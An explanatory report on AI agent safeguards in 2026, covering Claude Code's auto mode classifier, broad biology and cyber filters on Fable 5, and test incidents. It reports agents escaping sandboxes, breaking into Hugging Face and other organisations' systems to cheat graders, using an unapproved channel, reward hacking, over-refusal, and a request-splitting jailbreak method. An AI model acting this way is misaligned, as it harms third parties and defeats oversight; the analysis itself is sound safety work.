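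### What the tests found

Anthropic's first claims for auto mode were modest. The March engineering post tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR", for instance, and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code.)

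The engineers called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. To justify making it the default, Anthropic needed to compare it with what ordinary users do.

For that comparison it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) when given the same ones.

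| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having them approve every command as well would have added very little protection. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

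Anthropic then examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

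Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Over two weeks it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo retested auto mode on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement was general.

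Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the resistance, which makes the result weaker evidence for auto mode. Automated review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more vulnerable. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on that model from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

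### Objections and replies

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A programmer who might lose a week's work would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The lack of personal stakes also doesn't explain by itself why their performance fell during a session, although part of the fall may reflect that people who click through quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

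Anthropic's production data avoid this problem because they come from real work, but Anthropic did not assign the sessions to manual approval or auto mode at random. In March, it advised using auto mode in isolated environments and keeping careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, so those sessions could contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The gap held at every severity level tested, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. Anthropic also does not report how often each kind of session was flagged.

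All of this evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran, commissioned or took part in. Independent studies are less favourable to auto mode and more favourable to people.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. The prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them, so participants had little time to tire. People can apparently review an agent's actions when the prompts are few and clear.

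Yan's study also gives some support to automated review. In a second group, a model decided which actions to refer to the participant. It referred all seven cases of overreach and only three of the 11 legitimate actions. The participants then approved almost half of the overreach, so the model was better than they were at recognising actions outside the task. But some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not requested but many travellers would welcome.

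*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode and similar features in Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits and blocked 19 of the 52 that stayed within them. It barely distinguished between the two groups, although the other products approved more of the out-of-scope actions.

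The main cause was missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% in a repeat of the original test to 8%, and its rate of wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. A stronger classifier model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten to one, but only because that model refused to give second-stage verdicts and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

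These results fit the March finding that the classifier's main difficulty is judging consent. They also show how much the 89% figure depends on the choice of commands. Anthropic's testers faced clearly dangerous commands, which a classifier can recognise from the text. Other commands are dangerous only because the files belong to a colleague, which the user may know even if the classifier doesn't. Yang and colleagues did not test people on the same actions, so it is unclear how many users would have noticed.

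Getting users to state their limits is harder than the experiment makes it look, because the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key. In a third group, Yan had participants write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. A specific limit stated with the task may work better than a general rule written in advance, but neither study compared the two.

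### How companies use it

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents accounts from satisfied business customers whom Anthropic chose to feature. These accounts are weak evidence of how safe auto mode is, but they are useful for learning where experienced users still want a person involved.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had already started building something similar. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Zhou abandoned the project when auto mode arrived and now uses auto mode for all of his coding, often with three or four sessions in parallel. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. But Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and Nuro's engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous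 commands, such as deleting entire folders.

At Gusto, a software company serving small businesses, permission fatigue had been pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is effective. That figure does not show how many blocks were correct, though one Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, found the few he encountered reasonable. Kunsman, who said that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," still checks each command by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

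Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, set his own auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he does not want Claude to write to them on his behalf. He also says much of his confidence in the arrangement comes from the company's monitoring of its agents.

All three companies kept some human review or fixed restrictions where a mistake would affect other people or live systems. Similarly, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

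Companies also have a commercial reason to switch. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, and that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more pull requests. Those users may already have been more productive, but the drop in interruptions follows directly from the design.

### From an option to the default

Changing a default affects people who would never have changed the setting themselves. Vonk (2026), a programmer who had switched voluntarily in June, made this point in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*. He knew what he was turning on and accepted the consequences, but "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". To soften the change, Anthropic showed a notice and left pinned settings alone. It may also ask users who had chosen another default whether they want to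 switch.

In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise plans, API customers, and the large cloud platforms, saying it wanted to give administrators time to review the change. Administrators also had to configure the classifier, which initially trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the repositories linked to it. It may block an upload to the company's own storage until someone lists that storage as trusted.

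Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month, but it took slightly longer. In late September, its documentation still listed Enterprise sessions as starting with manual approval. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported on 28 September that auto mode had become the default from version 2.1.283. By early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, no longer limited to particular plans. Administrators can still turn it off.

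On 22 October Anthropic announced that, from the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organisations. Anthropic says its testing helped to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the data it published cover only Claude Code. Many users of the other apps are presumably not programmers, and they approve different kinds of action. Yan's participants, who also had no software background, stopped well over half of the overreach when they approved each action themselves. In those apps, a classifier may therefore have to outperform people who stop much more overreach than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers stopped.

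## The case for starting with broad filters and narrowing them

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option and made it the default after comparing it with human reviewers. Misuse filters are harder to try out this way. For its strongest public model of 2026, Anthropic instead launched with filters it knew blocked too much, then narrowed them.

Just after a capability jump, a developer may know that the old filter covers too little without knowing which other requests have become dangerous. Working that out takes time, but the developer can block a whole subject quickly because doing so takes little fine judgement. The broad filter frustrates many legitimate users, but the developer can narrow it later, while nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. Meanwhile, people who work on other subjects can use the new model straight away.

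### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a fallback model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user, rather than refusing the request.

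Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that this was enough. Well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research, and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a filter built around known weapons questions might not catch the request.

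Fable therefore fell back to Opus 4.8 on most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes sessions from users who never asked about biology.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra breadth a "safety margin". The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as well as those that are ambiguous or clearly harmful. This catches more harmful requests and limits the damage from jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a safeguard. A minor jailbreak may only unblock requests in the margin, which were unlikely to be dangerous.

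Amazon researchers soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak because every other model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The US government still imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Before access returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The cybersecurity filter, which was later narrowed, had become broader and also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

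### The August redesign of the biology filter

In August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a more precise one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the several weeks of work involved. Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted content from blocked content. It added detailed exemptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then created new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more of everything else.

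Fable could now answer many more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how a process from a biology course works, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version of the model, describes the same change as the filter firing 85% less often on *harmless* requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures would be close if such requests caused nearly all the earlier fallbacks, which is plausible for a product with so many ordinary users.

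By August, Anthropic had also replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 as the model that receives blocked biology requests. Anthropic defends this fallback by arguing that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable and so can give an attacker less help. This is an inability argument, and it needs to be checked again whenever the fallback model changes, because an upgrade gives better answers to every blocked user, including the few the filter was right to block.

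### Why a fall in blocks says little about misses

An 85% fall in blocks is a poor measure of how much the filter has improved, because it shows almost nothing about how many harmful requests get through. Suppose users send 1,000,000 biology queries, of which 100 are harmful. The launch filter blocks 90% of the harmless queries and 99 of the harmful ones. The table compares two possible replacements that both block 13.5% of the harmless queries, one of which catches 97 harmful queries and the other 50. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

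| | Launch filter | Replacement that catches 97 | Replacement that catches 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless queries blocked | 899,910 | 134,987 | 134,987 |
| Harmful queries blocked | 99 | 97 | 50 |
| Harmful queries let through | 1 | 3 | 50 |
| Total blocks | 900,009 | 135,084 | 135,037 |
| Fall in total blocks | | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The second replacement lets through almost 17 times as many harmful queries as the first, but total blocks fall by 85.0% in both cases because harmful queries are too rare to affect the total much. Precision, the share of blocked queries that are harmful, would also be misleading, because it rises from about one in 9,000 with the launch filter to one in 2,700 with the replacement that misses half of the harmful queries.

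To tell the two replacements apart, a developer has to run them on queries already known to be harmful and count the misses. Anthropic checked its new classifier on harmful content, but its August announcement gives no miss rate and says only that the classifier would "generally trigger". That description would fit a filter that caught 97 of the 100 harmful queries, and it might also fit one that caught 80.

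Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Retraining can reduce the overlap between the scores the classifier gives to harmless and harmful requests, so the developer can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic says retraining had this effect and that the new classifier is better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones. This is plausible because Anthropic used detailed rules and new training data, which are reasonable ways to help a classifier make that distinction. But raising the threshold alone could also have produced the 85% figure.

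### A better cybersecurity filter and a looser rule

The number of blocked requests can also fall because the developer decides to permit more. Anthropic announced that the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, released in September, produced 60% fewer false positives. It attributed part of the drop to letting users ask the model to find vulnerabilities in software, though not to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of those vulnerabilities.

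Suppose a programmer asks Fable to search the source code of a company's website for security holes. The filter was supposed to block this request under the old rules, but blocking it would be an error under the new ones. Blocks on such requests disappear because Anthropic has changed what the filter should block, not because the filter has become better at telling requests apart. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic describes the 60% more neutrally, as the average fall in interventions per Claude Code session, and attributes it to both changes without saying how much each contributed.

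The fall is also measured against the "previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the filter after July, some of the fall may only undo the extra blocking that the July classifier introduced.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has better evidence that the filter itself improved. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as patching known holes or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though still more than Opus 5. On a separate set of harmful examples, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning that they flagged essentially all of them. The August biology announcement lacked this kind of figure. Because the set of examples is fixed, the result shows less about attackers who adapt.

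The new rule lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that users install. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. The division is imperfect because anyone can read open-source code, but Anthropic's capability tests support it. In a test on open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found at least a basic flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Opus 5 at 79.4%. It was much better at exploiting the flaws it found, earning the top score on 17 targets against 4 for Opus 5. Opus 5 was already allowed to search source code, so blocking Fable from doing so would have withheld little from an attacker. The stronger model adds danger in writing exploits, which Fable 5.1 still blocks.

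Attempts to break the new filter mostly failed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran an automated attacker that got useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities and never got a working exploit from it alone. In ten sessions, though, its testers hid their target and split the job into requests that the rules allow, such as writing a fix and a test for the fix. Four of those sessions produced an exploit with the help of a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. Even so, a filter that judges each request by itself will not stop this method, because the rules allow each request.

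Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If all blocks fell into these two categories, the figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

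| Version | Reported change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks, 40% fewer biology blocks | Fable 5.1 |

### Verified access

Better classifiers cannot remove every false positive, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker might send exactly the same question, and a user can lie about who they are. Anthropic therefore keeps the filter broad for the public and lifts parts of it for some people after checking their identity and work.

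Anthropic runs two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, that let accepted organisations use Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable but more permissive safeguards in their field. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets help with professional research while the other safeguards stay in place. The programmes opened more slowly than the filters narrowed. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had just enrolled the first life scientists, in partnership with the US government. By November it had expanded both programmes, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams can also apply for advanced capabilities on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

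A second route gives people the model's results without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. Someone who can only receive a security alert or a patch for a vulnerability can do far less harm. Claude Security works roughly this way, scanning a customer's code and suggesting fixes. Enterprise customers can use it with Mythos 5.2 even if they have not joined the cybersecurity programme.

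Verification makes a broad public filter easier to defend, because blocked professionals can apply for access. It works less well for students, or for small laboratories without the time or standing to apply. It also moves some of the risk to approved organisations, which may have a dishonest employee or lose control of an account. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

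### Two other redesigns

OpenAI addressed the same problem by changing what the model writes, using a method it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers had commonly trained models to judge a request and then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the paper describing OpenAI's method, argues that the earlier approach works badly for dual-use subjects, because a general answer is often safe when a detailed one would not be, and the user's intent may be impossible to judge.

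Safe-completion training grades the answer instead. During training, the model loses reward if its answer breaks the safety rules, and more serious violations lose more. If the answer is safe, the model earns reward for being helpful. If a user asks how a dangerous bacterium spreads, a model trained this way might explain the biology but leave out laboratory instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than a model trained to refuse, especially on dual-use requests, and that its remaining failures were less severe.

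Safe-completions and fallbacks both make a mistaken block less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. A safe-completion gives a limited answer from the strong model, while a fallback gives a fuller one from a weaker model. A limited answer works well when the danger lies in practical detail, but a fallback is safer when even a short hint from a very capable model would help an attacker. Safe-completions also depend on the model's own training, so a jailbreak that changes the model's behaviour can defeat them, though a separate classifier can still catch the resulting output.

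Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate systems of this kind, trained on examples generated from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, in which one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. The system protected well against jailbreaks but was expensive to run. Because the second classifier judged the answer without seeing the request, attackers could also disguise harmful content so that it looked harmless on its own.

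Anthropic's second-generation classifier, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A probe that uses less computation first screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to the classifier.

| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |

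The new version therefore refused ordinary traffic almost 90% less often. Unlike the fall in Fable's biology blocks, this reduction came with published testing of what got through. Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the second-generation system. It describes the system as having strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful answers.

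Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter uses the same two-stage design, yet Fable's filters have been much more intrusive than a refusal rate of 0.05% would suggest. The main reason is probably that Anthropic tested the Constitutional Classifiers mainly on a narrow set of dangerous chemical and biological questions, while Fable's launch rules covered nearly all of biology. A more accurate classifier applies its rules more faithfully, so if the rules block most of a subject, only changing them will let those requests through.

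### The complaint and Anthropic's reply

Users complained about the broad filters from the start. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the overblocking as a running joke and quotes one observer's quip that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users also reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and stopped their sessions partway through a task.

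Testers outside Anthropic measured how much refusals lowered Fable 5's benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second-best result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 55.56% and dropped to 94th place when the testers counted refusals as failures. The drop was much smaller on another test, Agents' Last Exam, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, completed some of the diverted tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 22.0% overall.

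Anthropic had expected the frustration. In June, when it agreed to make a hidden safeguard visible to users, it told Fortune that false positives might increase as it refined its classifiers. Its main defence, given with the August redesign, was that holding Fable back until the safeguards were more precise would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The estimate is believable, since the redesigned biology filter arrived about two months after the launch.

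For most people, the broad filter was better than a delay. A programmer got a better model in June, and a biologist whose question fell back to Opus 4.8 got roughly the answer that was available before the launch. Interrupted sessions were a real drawback, as was the time people spent rewording innocent questions. But in its reply, Anthropic only compares the broad filter with waiting. It does not show that the filter had to be quite so broad at launch, and it seems Anthropic could have foreseen the need to exempt questions about reading a lab result.

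A harder problem for this approach is that most of the pressure after launch is to narrow the filters. People notice when a filter wrongly blocks them, and they complain, post jokes or switch to another product. An attacker whose request gets through has no reason to tell anyone. Anthropic looks for those cases by hiring outside testers, paying for reports of jailbreaks and examining the traffic it retains. Without that work, a developer responding to complaints could narrow its filters far too much while its figures for blocked requests kept improving.

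## The case for strengthening safeguards before removing any

Attackers who get past a filter don't report it, and a break-in by an agent during a test can also go unnoticed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The earliest break-in happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

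The incidents strengthened the case for responding to a jump in capability by adding safeguards before removing any. A more capable model is more likely to find gaps that weaker models missed, and it can do more damage when a safeguard fails. A sandbox's two-year record of containing earlier models is weak evidence that it will contain the next one. OpenAI drew this conclusion in a post about outside testing, writing that security and safety systems need to advance as capabilities do.

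The case for strengthening safeguards before removing any applies to protective safeguards, so a developer who accepts it can still delete a context reset or a rule about code comments. A developer who loosens one protective safeguard relies on the others, and just after a capability jump nobody has tested those against the new model. Strengthening them first may prove unnecessary, but the developer can usually reverse it.

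### Capability thresholds

OpenAI had written a version of this view into company policy well before the incidents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards.

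A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk. In cybersecurity, this means removing the bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it poses an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, this means it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model that can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target, given only a general goal, also meets the Critical threshold.

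OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases a model with High capability. If that capability is in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model, because a model able to break into well-defended systems is dangerous from the first time someone runs it with tools. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

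To assess a model's capabilities, testers try to draw out its full ability, using a version that rarely refuses and the best harness available. They treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. Staff then list the ways severe harm could happen, match each one to a safeguard and record how well the safeguard works. A group of senior staff reviews the resulting report and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

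In 2025, OpenAI said its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. This is an inability argument. Capability thresholds are meant to identify when that argument no longer holds, but they only help if they are set low enough. When GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale were involved in the most serious of the summer's incidents, OpenAI had rated Sol as High, below the level that triggers the Critical requirements for development.

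### The Hugging Face incident

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to learn which safeguards it needs. To measure what the model can do, they switch off some of the safeguards that would stop it. The newest and least understood model therefore runs with less protection than the models customers use, on tasks that reward breaking into things.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of this kind called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and data. An internal research model did most of this, though Sol agents also took part. For the test, OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking requests.

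The agents broke in to get answers to their test questions. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed over a channel nobody had approved. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they expected a stricter grader than the one OpenAI was using, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

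OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it uses on its products. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt can make a model over 100 times less likely to try to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym tasks. The company also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but had not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors' ability to detect this behaviour.

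Staff also missed warnings. One team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the outage meant. They repaired the affected service and let the tests resume, and agents soon regained access. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

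### The Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, across three incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such tests, provided the environment.

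The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that it did have access. While looking for its fictional target, Claude came across real systems and attacked them as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic had contacted two of the three victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed the attacks.

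In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a batch that the first scan had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. SecurityWeek reports that the wider search found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

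Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had been monitoring some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a developer checks a random 1% of runs, the sample has about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Sampling can work well for frequent problems, but it will usually miss a rare intrusion.

### What Anthropic added

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concluded that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, little else prevented the model from reaching the internet. The remedy is layered defence, in which several safeguards each have a chance to stop the same failure.

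Anthropic first added checks on isolation. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This makes the check as strong as the model being tested, unlike a fixed checklist.

Anthropic also asks that every prompt list the permitted targets and actions and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). The old prompt's claim became false when the sandbox failed, and it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as fake. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the sandbox, so it provides a second layer of protection.

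The last addition is real-time monitoring. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier checks for attempts to probe or leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers of models with reduced safeguards must now commit to similar practices.

These measures took time to build. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that Anthropic previously argued it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails.

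### Checks that volume outgrew

Anthropic had run into a related problem in the spring. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks in practice environments. If an environment has a flaw that lets the model cheat, training rewards the cheating. Anthropic had been screening for such flaws since Claude Sonnet 3.7 and expanded the screening with each generation until automated tools reviewed every environment, but a person still had to judge each one the tools flagged.

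By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, which it reinstated only after they had been fixed. The problem was the volume of material to review, as it had been with permission prompts. The screening had not become worse at recognising bad environments, and no model had evaded it.

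Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws in training contributed to the July incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to reward it. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to finish a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The experiment shows that bad environments can produce such behaviour, but not how much they contributed to the real incidents.

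In April, Anthropic had also begun a large security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It set computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and tightened many of its sandboxes. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially outside ones. A company can therefore strengthen many safeguards at once and still miss the setting where its models are least restrained.

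### OpenAI's pause and the release of Astra

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let each kind of work resume once it was safe. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never paused any development over safety before.

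OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its research environments. It separated risky work from the internet so that breaking one component should not be enough to get out. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

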